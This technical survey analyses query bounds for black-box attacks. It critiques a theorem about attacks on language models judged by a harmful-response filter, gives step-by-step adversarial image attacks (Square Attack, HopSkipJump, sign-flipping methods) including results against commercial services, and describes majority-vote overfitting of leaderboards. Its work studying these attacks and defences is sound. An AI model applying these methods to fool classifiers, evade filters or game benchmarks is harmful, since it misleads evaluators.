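A simple case contradicts the theorem. Suppose the target is a yes/no fact, with both values equally likely, and one answer reveals it exactly. Then I = 1 bit, and one query is enough for any δ. But the theorem requires ten queries for δ = 0.001 and twenty for δ = 0.000001.

The mistake is in the last steps of the proof. The proof starts from Fano's inequality, which relates the probability of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains. The queries must remove all of the initial uncertainty except the small remainder allowed by the tolerated errors. The proof shows that this remainder is at most log2(1/δ), but then uses log2(1/δ) as the amount of information the queries must supply. That can't be right for a yes/no target, which has only 1 bit of uncertainty.

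For two equally likely values, the correct limit is N ≥ (1 − H(δ))/I, which follows from a result given by Scarlett and Cevher. At δ = 0.01 this limit is 0.92/I, while the theorem gives 6.6/I.

The factor log(1/δ) does belong in the query count when answers are noisy. If a reviewer is sometimes wrong, the optimizer can repeat the question and tally the answers, and each repetition reduces the chance of a wrong conclusion by a roughly constant factor. The number of repetitions needed to bring that chance down to δ therefore grows in proportion to log(1/δ). Kaneko and Baldwin's second theorem describes a strategy of this kind, but it can't justify a lower limit that is supposed to hold for every evaluator.

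A useful limit does follow from Fano's inequality when the target is one of K equally likely possibilities, such as a hidden text:

1. The initial uncertainty is log2 K bits.
2. After the queries, the attacker makes a guess that is wrong with probability at most δ. Whether the guess is right accounts for at most 1 bit of remaining uncertainty.
3. If it is wrong, at most log2 K bits are needed to identify the true target, which adds at most δ log2 K on average.
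4. The queries must supply the rest. If each supplies at most I bits, then

N ≥ ((1 − δ) log2 K − 1)/I.

With K = 2^20, I = 1 and δ = 0.01, the lower limit is 18.8, so an optimizer needs at least 19 queries, and halving takes 20. Kaneko and Baldwin also derive this formula. They then simplify it to log2(1/δ)/I for cases where K is large enough, but for any fixed K the simplification fails once δ is small enough. With K = 2 the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no useful limit for attacks whose only target is a success-or-failure flag.

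In an adaptive search, the value of I must cover the late queries as well as the early ones. Suppose a 10-bit password protects a 1,000-bit text, and the system answers yes/no questions about the password and releases the text when given the correct one. At the start, no query reveals more than 1 bit on average, since a guess at the password has one chance in 1,024 of releasing the text. Putting I = 1 into the formula gives a minimum of 989 queries at δ = 0.01. But ten questions reveal the password, and an eleventh query releases the whole text. The formula is sound, but I = 1 is too low for that last query.

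The measured slope near −1 is still an empirical finding about these models and attack methods, but its meaning is less clear, at least for the harmful responses. For those, an automatic filter used only the response to judge whether an attack had succeeded. The attacker saw the response in all four settings, so token probabilities and reasoning could not add any information about the filter's verdict. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated I by training a small neural network to relate what the attacker saw to success. Differences in the estimates between settings may therefore reflect how easily that network could recognize a success, or how often successes occurred.

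The success rate alone could produce much of the slope. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, each verdict carries at most 0.011 bits, and if one in 100 succeeds, at most 0.081 bits. The higher rate requires a tenth as many queries and raises the maximum information per verdict about sevenfold, giving a slope of about −1.2 even for an attacker who learns nothing from the answers.

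## Adaptive search against image classifiers

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. To make a classifier mislabel the photograph with only slight changes, an optimizer has to find which numbers to raise and which to lower. Without a copy of the classifier, it has to infer this from the results of its queries. In under a decade, researchers have cut the number of queries needed per picture from millions to, in many cases, a few dozen.

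### Estimating a slope from scores

Let F(x) be the score the optimizer wants to raise, such as the probability of the label "dog". The slope, or gradient, ∇F lists how fast F rises with each of the d numbers in the picture. The obvious way to measure it is to nudge one number up and down by a small amount σ and compare the scores:

∂F/∂x_i ≈ [F(x + σe_i) − F(x − σe_i)] / 2σ,

where e_i changes only the ith number. A full slope takes 2d queries, or about 301,000 for the photograph above, and the optimizer needs a new slope after every step. ZOO, an early attack from 2017, measured slopes number by number. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, put the cost of such methods at millions of queries per picture on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels.

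Their own method nudges all the numbers at once. It draws n random directions u_1, …, u_n, tries each one forwards and backwards, and computes

g = (1/2nσ) Σ [F(x + σu_i) − F(x − σu_i)] u_i.

Directions that raise the score get a positive weight and directions that lower it get a negative one. On average g equals the true slope, but with few directions it also contains a large random error, whose squared length is about d/n times that of the slope. The cosine of the angle between g and the true slope is therefore about

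1/√(1 + d/n),

where 1 would be a perfect estimate and 0 a useless one. A cosine of 0.1 takes about d/99 directions, which is 31 for a small picture of 32 × 32 pixels and 1,520 for the photograph. For a given quality of estimate, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

A rough estimate of the gradient is often enough for an attack to succeed. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when they used the right signs for the top 20 to 30% of the gradient's entries.

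Ilyas and colleagues needed an average of 4,910 queries with random directions on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pictures with ten labels, and 24,780 on ImageNet. Each search had to make the classifier give a wrong label chosen in advance. The ImageNet classifier takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, which contain 87 times as many numbers as CIFAR-10 pictures, but the searches needed only five times as many queries. The two classifiers differ in other ways too, but judging the difficulty by the number of dimensions alone would clearly overestimate it.

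### How structure in pictures shrinks the search

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so an optimizer can change whole tiles instead of single pixels. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) search for a change of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarge it to cover the photograph. This reduces the number of unknowns by a factor of 49, from 150,528 to 3,072.

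Neighbouring entries of the slope are only partly similar. Liu and colleagues found that in convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small sliding filters, the largest 2% of entries changed sign from one pixel to the next. Tiles can't follow such a fine pattern, so they presumably work because the weaker, smoother part of the slope is enough to change the label.

The size limit also helps the optimizer. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that when no number in the image may change by more than ε, successful exploits usually change nearly every number by the full ε. The optimizer then only has to choose whether to raise or lower each number by ε.

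A more drastic option is to search in the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into a short list of numbers and reconstructs them. This smaller space may contain no exploit close enough to the original. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that earlier searches of this type often stalled for tens of thousands of queries. They instead decode two codes and add the difference between the resulting pictures to the original photograph. The original keeps its fine detail, and if each code has k numbers, the possible changes have up to 2k dimensions instead of k. An autoencoder trained on ImageNet also worked for pictures of places and faces, so the optimizer doesn't need a new one for every collection.

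### The Square Attack step by step

The Square Attack exploits tiles and full-sized changes without ever estimating a slope. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels and a limit of 0.05, it works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each of the three colours by 0.05 at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. At first it covers 5% of the picture, which makes it 50 pixels wide. Its area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, so the last squares are 3 pixels wide.
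3. Inside the square, set the change in each colour to +0.05 or −0.05 at random, with the same sign for every pixel. This overwrites any earlier change there.
4. Submit the picture, keep the square only if the correct label's lead has shrunk, and return to step 2 until a wrong label has the highest score.

The attack uses the scores only to test for success and to decide whether the new picture is better than the old one. It therefore gets at most one bit from each comparison, and its efficiency comes from good guesses about what to try.

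Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how much each guess contributes by replacing parts of the design. They tested each version against ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on 1,000 pictures. Every version succeeded on every picture within 10,000 queries.

| Pixels changed at each step | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Separate for each pixel | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
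| Scattered | Separate for each pixel | Random noise | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Separate for each pixel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the changed pixels into a square makes the largest difference. The stripes mainly speed up the easy cases. With the final design, they cut the median number of queries from 26 to 11 but the average only from 91 to 73. Against another convolutional network, VGG-16-BN, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the pictures.

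The sliding filters plausibly explain why squares work better. Suppose a filter looks at 3 × 3 pixels at a time and the optimizer may change 36 pixels. The changes can affect the filter's output most when all nine pixels in view have changed. The filter fits entirely inside a 6 × 6 square in 16 positions, inside a 3 × 12 rectangle in 10, and inside a 2 × 18 strip in none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the nearest shape to one, always maximizes this count. The argument covers only the first layer of the network and only an upper limit on the effect, so the experiment is the better evidence.

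They also prove that a related random search eventually reaches a point where the slope is almost zero. This does not guarantee success, because the correct label may still have the highest score there. The proof assumes a smooth function and no limit on the size of the change.

On ResNet-50, the Square Attack used an average of 73 queries. Bandits, which estimates gradients, averaged 727 and failed on 1.4% of the images. SignHunter, which flips signs in blocks, averaged 129.

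### Learning from past scores

The Square Attack keeps only its best image, while RIBA, a method from Krone and colleagues, stores every change it has tried and the resulting score. RIBA trains a very small network on these records to predict the score of a new change. The optimizer then uses the predictions to adjust its next proposal 120 times before it queries the real classifier again.

The comparison of the two methods covered one network for small pictures and two for ImageNet. One of the ImageNet networks, ViT-B/16, is a transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to each other instead of sliding filters across it. Both methods succeeded on at least 99% of the pictures in every test.

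| Classifier | Square Attack: median (average) | RIBA: median (average) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small pictures | 67 (147) | 50 (107) |
| Inception v3, convolutional | 31 (221) | 66 (239) |
| ViT-B/16, transformer | 102 (204) | 79 (311) |

The Square Attack's median query count was three times as high on the transformer as on Inception, although its average was slightly lower. Krone and colleagues suggest that the stripes, which the attack's designers chose for convolutional networks, work badly on transformers. That would fit the earlier finding that stripes mostly help with easy pictures. The attack seems to have needed more queries for easy pictures on the transformer, but no more for difficult ones.

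On Inception, RIBA needed more queries than the other method for most images but fewer for the hardest 5%, and its average was lower, at 2,069 queries against 2,779. On the transformer, RIBA had a better median but a worse average.

The number of queries also depends on how the optimizer uses the scores. RIBA averaged 107 queries on small images when it used the logarithms of the probabilities, and 579 when it used the probabilities themselves. A confident classifier's probabilities barely change at first, and the logarithm magnifies those small changes.

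RIBA can also submit changes in batches, so it waits for answers fewer times. With batches of 8, it needed 24 rounds on average, or 192 queries. With batches of 64, it needed 13 rounds but more than 800 queries. A limit on rounds would therefore restrict this optimizer much less than a limit on queries.

### Searching with labels alone

When a classifier returns only a label, a small change to a picture usually leaves the label unchanged, so an optimizer has no slope to measure. One remedy is to build a score from many labels. In their 2018 experiments, Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to many copies of a picture and scored it by the share that still received the target label. This share rises as the picture becomes more securely classified under that label, but each estimate takes many queries, which helps explain their median of 2.7 million.

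A method that works at the boundary where the label changes needs fewer queries. The optimizer starts with a picture that already has a wrong label, such as the original with heavy noise added, and submits an equal mixture of that picture and the original. If the mixture's label is still wrong, the boundary lies between the mixture and the original. Otherwise, it lies between the mixture and the starting picture. This procedure, called bisection, halves the remaining interval with each query.

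The Boundary Attack of 2018 takes random steps along the boundary that bring the picture closer to the original. It keeps a step if the label stays wrong and discards it otherwise. The discarded steps also contain information about where the boundary runs, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, make use of it. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Bisect between the current picture and the original to get close to the boundary.
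2. Make B small random changes u_1, …, u_B from that point. Let φ_b be 1 if the label is wrong after change b, and −1 if it is right. The average of φ_b u_b points away from the correct label. B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the number of rounds.
3. Move in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and begin again.

Labels are informative at the boundary because about half of the random changes fall on each side. If the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, a calculation like the one for scores gives a cosine of about √(2B/(2B + πd)) between the direction estimated from B labels and the true one. For a small picture with 3,072 numbers (d = 3,072), a cosine of 0.1 takes about 49 labels. Reaching the same cosine with scores takes 62 queries, because the optimizer tries each of 31 directions both ways.

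With label feedback, many of the extra queries go to reaching the boundary and staying there. In a high-dimensional space, almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary, so nearly all random changes to a point slightly too far to one side would get the same label. Chen and colleagues therefore bisect to a tolerance of d^(−3/2) when they minimize Euclidean distance. For the photograph with d = 150,528 numbers, the bisection takes 26 queries per round. The search also starts with a heavily altered picture and needs many rounds to bring it close to the original.

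The table compares the method with the Boundary Attack on 100 ImageNet pictures. It gives the median, across those pictures, of the largest change to any pixel value.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | Boundary Attack, chosen label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.262 | 0.057 | 0.615 | 0.329 |
| 5,000 | 0.234 | 0.017 | 0.596 | 0.219 |
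| 20,000 | 0.030 | 0.007 | 0.326 | 0.091 |

HopSkipJump came close to the usual limit of 0.05 after 1,000 queries when any wrong label was acceptable, but it had not reached that limit after 20,000 queries when it had to produce a specific label. *Back in Black* reports that by 2021 a label-only attack called SurFree could find an exploit in 500 queries or fewer, although SurFree limits the Euclidean size of the change rather than the largest single change.

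### Flipping blocks of signs

Another group of label-only methods, beginning with RayS in 2020, searches only among patterns of pluses and minuses. RayS starts with a plus for every pixel value, which brightens the whole picture, and uses bisection to find the distance r at which the label changes. It then flips the signs in one half of the picture, then in the other half, then in each quarter, and so on. It keeps a flip if the flip reduces r, and the search succeeds when r is at most ε.

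Measuring r for every flip takes many queries. ADBA, a method from 2025, instead tests two flips at the same distance. If only one still produces a wrong label, that flip is better, and the comparison has taken two queries. If both do, ADBA shortens the distance until their results differ or it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

Guessing sign patterns at random is far less efficient than averaging many poor directions. Liu and colleagues derive a number of guesses that gives an even chance of finding one pattern with a cosine of 0.1 to the true slope. For 3,072 numbers, it is about 15 trillion. The formula overestimates the number needed, and a normal approximation suggests tens of millions, but even that is far more than the 49 labels that suffice for averaging at the boundary.

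Liu and colleagues improve on ADBA in two ways. First, they choose a better starting pattern without making any queries. They split the photograph into small blocks, measure how strongly each spatial frequency varies across them, and generate noise with the same mix of frequencies. They use the signs of that noise as the pattern. In their tests on ResNet-50, the label changed at an average distance of 0.078 along this pattern, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's starting pattern.

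Second, they flip each connected run of equal signs as a single unit, whereas RayS and ADBA cut the picture at fixed places regardless of the pattern. Grouping by runs reduces about 150,000 numbers to between 6,000 and 20,000 units, depending on the block size. The gain depends on starting from a pattern. On one adversarially trained network, both ways of dividing the picture succeeded in 45% of cases when the search began with all pluses.

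### How fast pictures fall without scores

The success curves below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a large CLIP model on the ObjectNet image collection. The CLIP model is a transformer trained to match pictures with text. For both classifiers, the limit is 0.05 and any wrong label counts as a success.

| Queries allowed | ResNet-50: Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50: ADBA | CLIP: Liu and colleagues | CLIP: ADBA |
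|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55% | 22.5% | 39.5% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 66% | 49.5% | 50% | 20.5% |
| 500 | 92% | 87.5% | 67.5% | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 93.5% | 78.5% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 99% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| 15,000 | – | – | 98% | 95.5% |
| 40,000 | – | – | 100% | 99.5% |

The better method helps most at small query budgets. At 50 queries it more than doubles ADBA's success rate on ResNet-50, but at 3,000 there is very little room left to improve. On CLIP, half of the pictures took no more than 100 queries to attack successfully, but the last few took tens of thousands. A limit of 1,000 queries per picture would have protected about a fifth of the CLIP pictures and almost none of the ResNet-50 ones.

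Each test used 200 pictures, so a rate near 50% is uncertain by about seven points either way, and even with a rate of 100%, one or two pictures in every hundred could be resistant.

The paper's figures for some older methods look too low. It reports a 21% success rate for HopSkipJump on ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries. In Chen and colleagues' own test on the same type of network, the median change had fallen to 0.017 by that point, so more than half of the pictures were well within the 0.05 limit. The two tests used different pictures and may have used different settings. Either way, the new method's curve is more trustworthy than its reported lead over HopSkipJump.

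Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services. At the 0.05 limit, they succeeded on 100% of pictures for Imagga and Google, 90% for Baidu and 75% for Tencent, with median query counts between 21 and 23. Choosing the block size takes about 15 queries per picture, so most successes came almost as soon as the search itself began. A version with a fixed block size had medians between 6 and 22 but succeeded less often. At a limit of 0.1, the main version succeeded on at least 97% of pictures for every service, with medians of 15 to 17.

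When a service has thousands of overlapping labels, its top label can change from one correct description to another. A count of about 20 queries means much less if such a change counts as a success. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google's service with a photograph of a rifle in 2017, they tried to lower the highest score of any label related to guns, so a switch from "weapon" to "firearm" would not have helped them.

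### Reaching a chosen label

A label-only search for a particular label needs a starting direction that leads to that label. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how rare such directions are. They took the difference between the original image and another photograph, kept only the sign of each value, and followed the resulting direction to see whether the wanted label appeared. With an unrelated photograph, the label appeared in 21% of cases on CIFAR-10, 3.6% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on ImageNet. With a photograph of the wanted object, the rates were 39%, 12% and 10%.

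GuidedRay begins with one or more photographs of the target object. It rotates, crops or recolours them, or adds noise, and uses one query to test each resulting direction. Once a direction works, it refines that direction's signs as RayS does.

Variety among the candidates mattered in a CIFAR-10 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, which compared sets of 200 candidate directions. In the least varied sets, 38% of the directions worked, but 27% of the sets contained no working direction. If the candidates had been independent, almost every set would have contained one, so 200 near-copies gave little more chance of finding a working direction than a few independent candidates would. In the most varied sets, a similar share of the directions worked (40%), but only 2% of the sets contained none.

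| Queries allowed | CIFAR-10, limit 0.03 | CIFAR-100, limit 0.03 | ImageNet, limit 0.2 | ImageNet, limit 0.2, 30 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14.4% | 2.3% | 17.1% | 36.2% |
| 1,000 | 31.3% | 5.3% | 24.6% | 50.9% |
| 3,000 | 69.5% | 21.6% | 35.6% | 71.3% |
| 5,000 | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% | 77.4% |

The first three columns use a single photograph of the wanted object. Using 30 photographs nearly doubled the success rate on ImageNet at 5,000 queries, without any extra access to the classifier. Plain RayS, which starts with all pluses, didn't succeed on any of the 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

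These rates are far below those for any wrong label, even though the ImageNet tests allowed changes four times as large as those Liu and colleagues allowed. Liu and colleagues don't expect their frequency-based start to solve this problem, because it contains no information about what the target object looks like.

### Adversarially trained classifiers

In adversarial training, developers repeatedly search for exploits against a network and train it to label them correctly. Attacks then succeed much less often within a given number of queries. Liu and colleagues' method succeeded within 1,000 queries on 97.5% of pictures against the ordinary ResNet-50, but on 48.5% against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, or 50.5% with a fixed block size. On CIFAR-10, the rates against an adversarially trained network were 21% and 22.5%. GuidedRay's success rate at 5,000 queries fell from 81% on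 an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 5.7% on each of two defended ones.

On the defended ImageNet network, successful searches took a median of only 90 queries. This suggests that adversarial training doesn't slow every search by the same factor. Many pictures may have no exploit within the permitted distance, in which case the success curve levels off below 100%.

Krone and colleagues found some evidence for such a ceiling when they attacked one of the best defended CIFAR-10 networks on 100 pictures. RIBA, which used the network's scores and up to 10,000 queries per picture, succeeded on 18%. PGD, a standard attack that calculates exact slopes from a copy of the network, also succeeded on 18% after up to 10,000 steps. If lack of information had been the main obstacle, PGD should have done better because it had full access to the network.

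But an attack with full access can also miss exploits that exist. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested handwritten-digit classifiers that had been trained to resist changes with a limit on each pixel, but they let the attacker make changes with a limit on Euclidean size instead. At one limit, the networks still labelled 59.8% of the images correctly after 100 restarts of PGD, but only 16.7% after the Square Attack with 10,000 queries. PGD follows the network's gradients, which were misleading here, a problem known as gradient masking. The Square Attack was not affected because it compares scores directly. Agreement between two very different attacks, as in Krone and colleagues' test, is therefore better evidence of a ceiling than the failure of either one alone.

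### How far the counts generalize

These searches all look for an exploit very close to the original picture. Ordinary networks have many such exploits, as the distance of 0.078 for Liu and colleagues' unrefined start shows. An optimizer that can submit any essay or program has more freedom, but its successes are less certain to be real exploits.

Bisection also relies heavily on the classifier always giving the same picture the same label. If an evaluator gave a random wrong answer 2% of the time, all 26 answers in one bisection would be right only 59% of the time. Repeating each query until it had been made three times, then taking the majority answer, would raise this to 97% but require 78 queries instead of 26. Methods that average many answers are less affected by such errors.

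Exploits that must work under random variation can take many more queries to find. Ilyas and colleagues searched for images that would keep a chosen wrong label when randomly rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction. They needed 3.78 million queries on average for ten ImageNet images, about 150 times as many as without the rotations, even though they allowed changes twice as large. An evaluator that randomly rotated its inputs before judging them would be similarly hard to exploit.

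Some of the efficiency carries over to other image tasks. Within 50 queries for each image, Liu and colleagues' method succeeded on 39.5% of images against a system that locates objects and 33.5% against one that outlines them. The methods are less suited to other kinds of input, because the squares, stripes and frequency patterns all rely on how image networks process neighbouring pixels. Even switching from convolutional networks to a transformer made the Square Attack's early successes rarer. With text, an optimizer can't make a word slightly brighter or find a series of valid sentences halfway, a quarter of the way and an eighth of the way between two others, so it would need a different way to make small changes before it could use these methods.

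## Test sets and leaderboards used many times

A submission's score on a hidden test set of n examples is the share of its labels that are correct. This score only estimates the submission's accuracy on new examples from the same source, so an exploit can score well on the test set without being accurate in general.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 examples and two equally common labels. A random labeling has a true accuracy of 50%, and its score has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. An optimizer that submits 1,000 random labelings and keeps the best can expect a score about 3.2 standard deviations above average, or 51.6%. Reaching 60% this way would take roughly 10^89 submissions.

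### Combining weak submissions by majority vote

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a much better use of the same 1,000 answers. In a slightly strengthened version of their method, the optimizer flips every label in each submission that scored below half, then submits the majority label across all 1,000 for each example.

To find the resulting score, let the labels be +1 and −1, where y_j is the true label of example j and u_ij is the guess for it in submission i.

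1. Let D_i be the average of u_ij × y_j over all n examples, which equals twice the accuracy minus 1. For random guesses, D_i is close to normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n.
2. Reversing the low scorers turns D_i into |D_i|, whose average is √(2/(πn)). For n = 10,000 this is 0.008, so the average submission now scores 50.4%.
3. On any one example, count each correct vote as +1 and each wrong vote as −1. The sum of k votes has mean k√(2/(πn)) and standard deviation of about √k. The majority is right when the sum is positive, which has probability Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
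4. For small z, Φ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/√(2π). When k is well below n, the expected score is therefore

1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n).

With k = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the score is about 60%, although the submission is still no better than a coin toss on new examples. Blum and Hardt's version discards the low scorers instead of reversing them, which leaves about half as many votes and gives a score of about 57%.

A gain of g above one half takes about π²g²n submissions, which is n/40 for 5 points and n/10 for 10 points. Doubling the size of the test set only doubles the number of submissions needed. Only coarse rounding of the scores offers much protection, because Blum and Hardt's proof holds for errors of up to 1/√n, or one percentage point here. Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests, rounded to 0.00001 at the time.

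The vote uses only one bit from each answer, whether the score was above half. If the exact scores are used, about 1,500 submissions should be enough to determine all 10,000 labels, based on the earlier formula for hidden strings (2n/log2 n).

The method also works when the optimizer starts with good models. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 2,000 of the 10,000 examples. The optimizer submits 500 combinations that choose between the two models at random on each example, and then takes the vote. The vote gets about 65% of those 2,000 examples right instead of half, which adds 3 points to the score without any real improvement. That could be enough to top a close leaderboard.

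### How many queries a test set can answer accurately

If the optimizer fixes all its submissions in advance, a test set can score an almost unlimited number of them accurately. With n test examples, the probability that any of k scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k × e^(−2ε²n). With n = 10,000, there is a more than 99% chance that even 10^19 fixed submissions would all score within 5 points of their true accuracy. The majority vote's score is off by more than 5 points after about 250 submissions, because the last submission depends on the earlier scores.

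The study of this problem is called *adaptive data analysis*. It covers any query for the average of some quantity over the population, such as a model's accuracy. An evaluator that returns exact averages over its sample of n examples can stay accurate for at most on the order of n adaptive queries. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that adding random noise to each answer raises this limit to the order of n², ignoring logarithmic factors.

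The majority vote suggests why, since noise with standard deviation σ often hides whether a submission's score without noise was above or below half. If σ is much larger than the natural spread of the scores, the gain falls to about √k/(2πσn). With σ = 5 points and n = 10,000, reaching 60% takes about 100,000 submissions instead of 1,000. Increasing the noise in proportion to √k/n keeps the gain constant, and the noise stays small as long as k is well below n².

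Dwork and colleagues' proof covers every optimizer. It relies on differential privacy, which means that changing any single example barely changes the probabilities of a randomized method's outputs. An optimizer that learns almost nothing about individual examples can't tailor a submission to them. But in their theorem, halving the permitted error cuts the number of queries the guarantee covers by a factor of about 32. Later work improved on this.

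Hardt and Ullman, followed by Steinke and Ullman, showed that no computationally efficient method can do substantially better than n² in general, given standard assumptions in cryptography. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, explain how the attack works:

1. The optimizer sets up a population of numbered items, far larger than the sample, and gives each item its own secret key.
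2. It encrypts its queries so that reading an item's value requires that item's key. The evaluator has keys only for its n sample items, so it has to base its answers on them.
3. Accurate answers gradually reveal which items are in the sample, and about n² queries are enough to identify them.
4. A final query has the value 1 on the sample and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 1 on the sample but close to 0 in the population, and the evaluator can't tell the difference.

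In 2016, Elder objected that this optimizer has far more information than the evaluator, because it chose the population itself and didn't need queries to learn about it. Elder studied a model in which both start with the same information, and could show only a weaker limit of about n⁴ queries for one family of methods.

Nissim and colleagues restored the n² limit for efficient methods without giving the optimizer this advantage. They used public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. The optimizer learns the public key through ordinary queries and then proceeds as before. They also showed that no attack with this structure can defeat every evaluator with unlimited computing power, so Elder's objection still matters for such evaluators. Real test sets don't contain encryption keys. The n² limit restricts what anyone can guarantee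 for all populations, but it doesn't predict when a particular benchmark will fail. Elder's objection doesn't apply to the majority vote, which needs no knowledge of the population.

The noise must also be hard to predict. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves, with the help of ChatGPT, that an optimizer with unlimited computing power can defeat any evaluator that uses no randomness, using on the order of n log n queries. The optimizer lists every sample that fits the answers so far and asks questions that each rule out a constant fraction of them, much like the halving search described earlier. Against optimizers with realistic computing power, pseudorandom noise is enough for an evaluator to withstand on the order of n² queries.

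### Releasing fewer answers

An evaluator can withstand more queries if it doesn't answer every one in full. Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* uses a training set, which the optimizer can examine freely, and a hidden holdout set. The optimizer proposes a model or a statistic. If its value on the training set is also about right for the population, the evaluator confirms this and reveals nothing more. Otherwise it returns an estimate based on the holdout. The number of queries can then be exponential in n, as long as the optimizer overfits the training set at most about n² times.

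Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is designed for competitions, where only the best result so far matters. If a submission beats the previous best by more than a margin η, the evaluator publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the last published score.

The majority vote gains little from such a leaderboard. The i-th random labeling has a 1/i chance of being the best so far, so 1,000 of them set only about 7.5 records on average, even when no margin is required. The general proof counts possible sequences of answers, as Głuch and Urbanke's did. With a margin of η, there can be only about 1/η improvements, so a few numbers describe everything the optimizer has seen. With a suitable margin, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas the majority vote produces an error of order √(k/n) on an ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder avoids the n² limit because it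 doesn't guarantee an accurate score for every submission.

Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, using 4,000 hidden labels. The majority vote produced a large false gain on a Kaggle-style leaderboard but almost none on the Ladder. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on the Ladder, the top ten barely changed. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder did no harm but not that it was needed.

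The Ladder does not always prevent overfitting. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports an attack that severely overfits the Ladder when the test set is small. If each account has its own Ladder, a participant with M accounts gets M sets of answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test set must then grow in proportion to M.

A more common problem may be that modern benchmarks report several scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that a submission can then be the best under one weighting of the tasks but not under another, which allows many more submissions to set records. If users may choose any weighting, the test set size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Once the number of criteria reaches a modest multiple of log k, the test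 set needs on the order of √k examples, which is the n² limit again.

They tested this on stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Their optimizer submitted random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the successful rules by majority vote. It made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other three. With single-score feedback, it saw a submission's overall score only when that score set a new record. With task-level feedback, it saw a submission's score on every task unless an earlier submission had scored at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A false winner ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

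| Benchmark | False winners, single score | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

None of the combined systems ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. The single-score feedback required no minimum margin of improvement, which helps explain its high rates of false winners. On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of more than half a point reduced false winners to 8.4% with a single score, but only to 66.8% with task scores. Larger margins can also hide real progress.

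### What happened to heavily used test sets

Ordinary research has produced much less overfitting than these deliberate attacks, even after years of test set reuse. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell on the new sets, but each percentage point gained on the old sets corresponded to more than one point on the new ones, so later models lost less than earlier ones. If reuse had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, because they had benefited from more feedback. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder pictures.

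Kaggle contests provide a similar check, since they show a public leaderboard during the contest but decide the final ranking on separate data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites a 2019 analysis of over one hundred contests by Roelofs and colleagues, which found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One exception is a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). One team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it led the public leaderboard but finished eighth in the final ranking.

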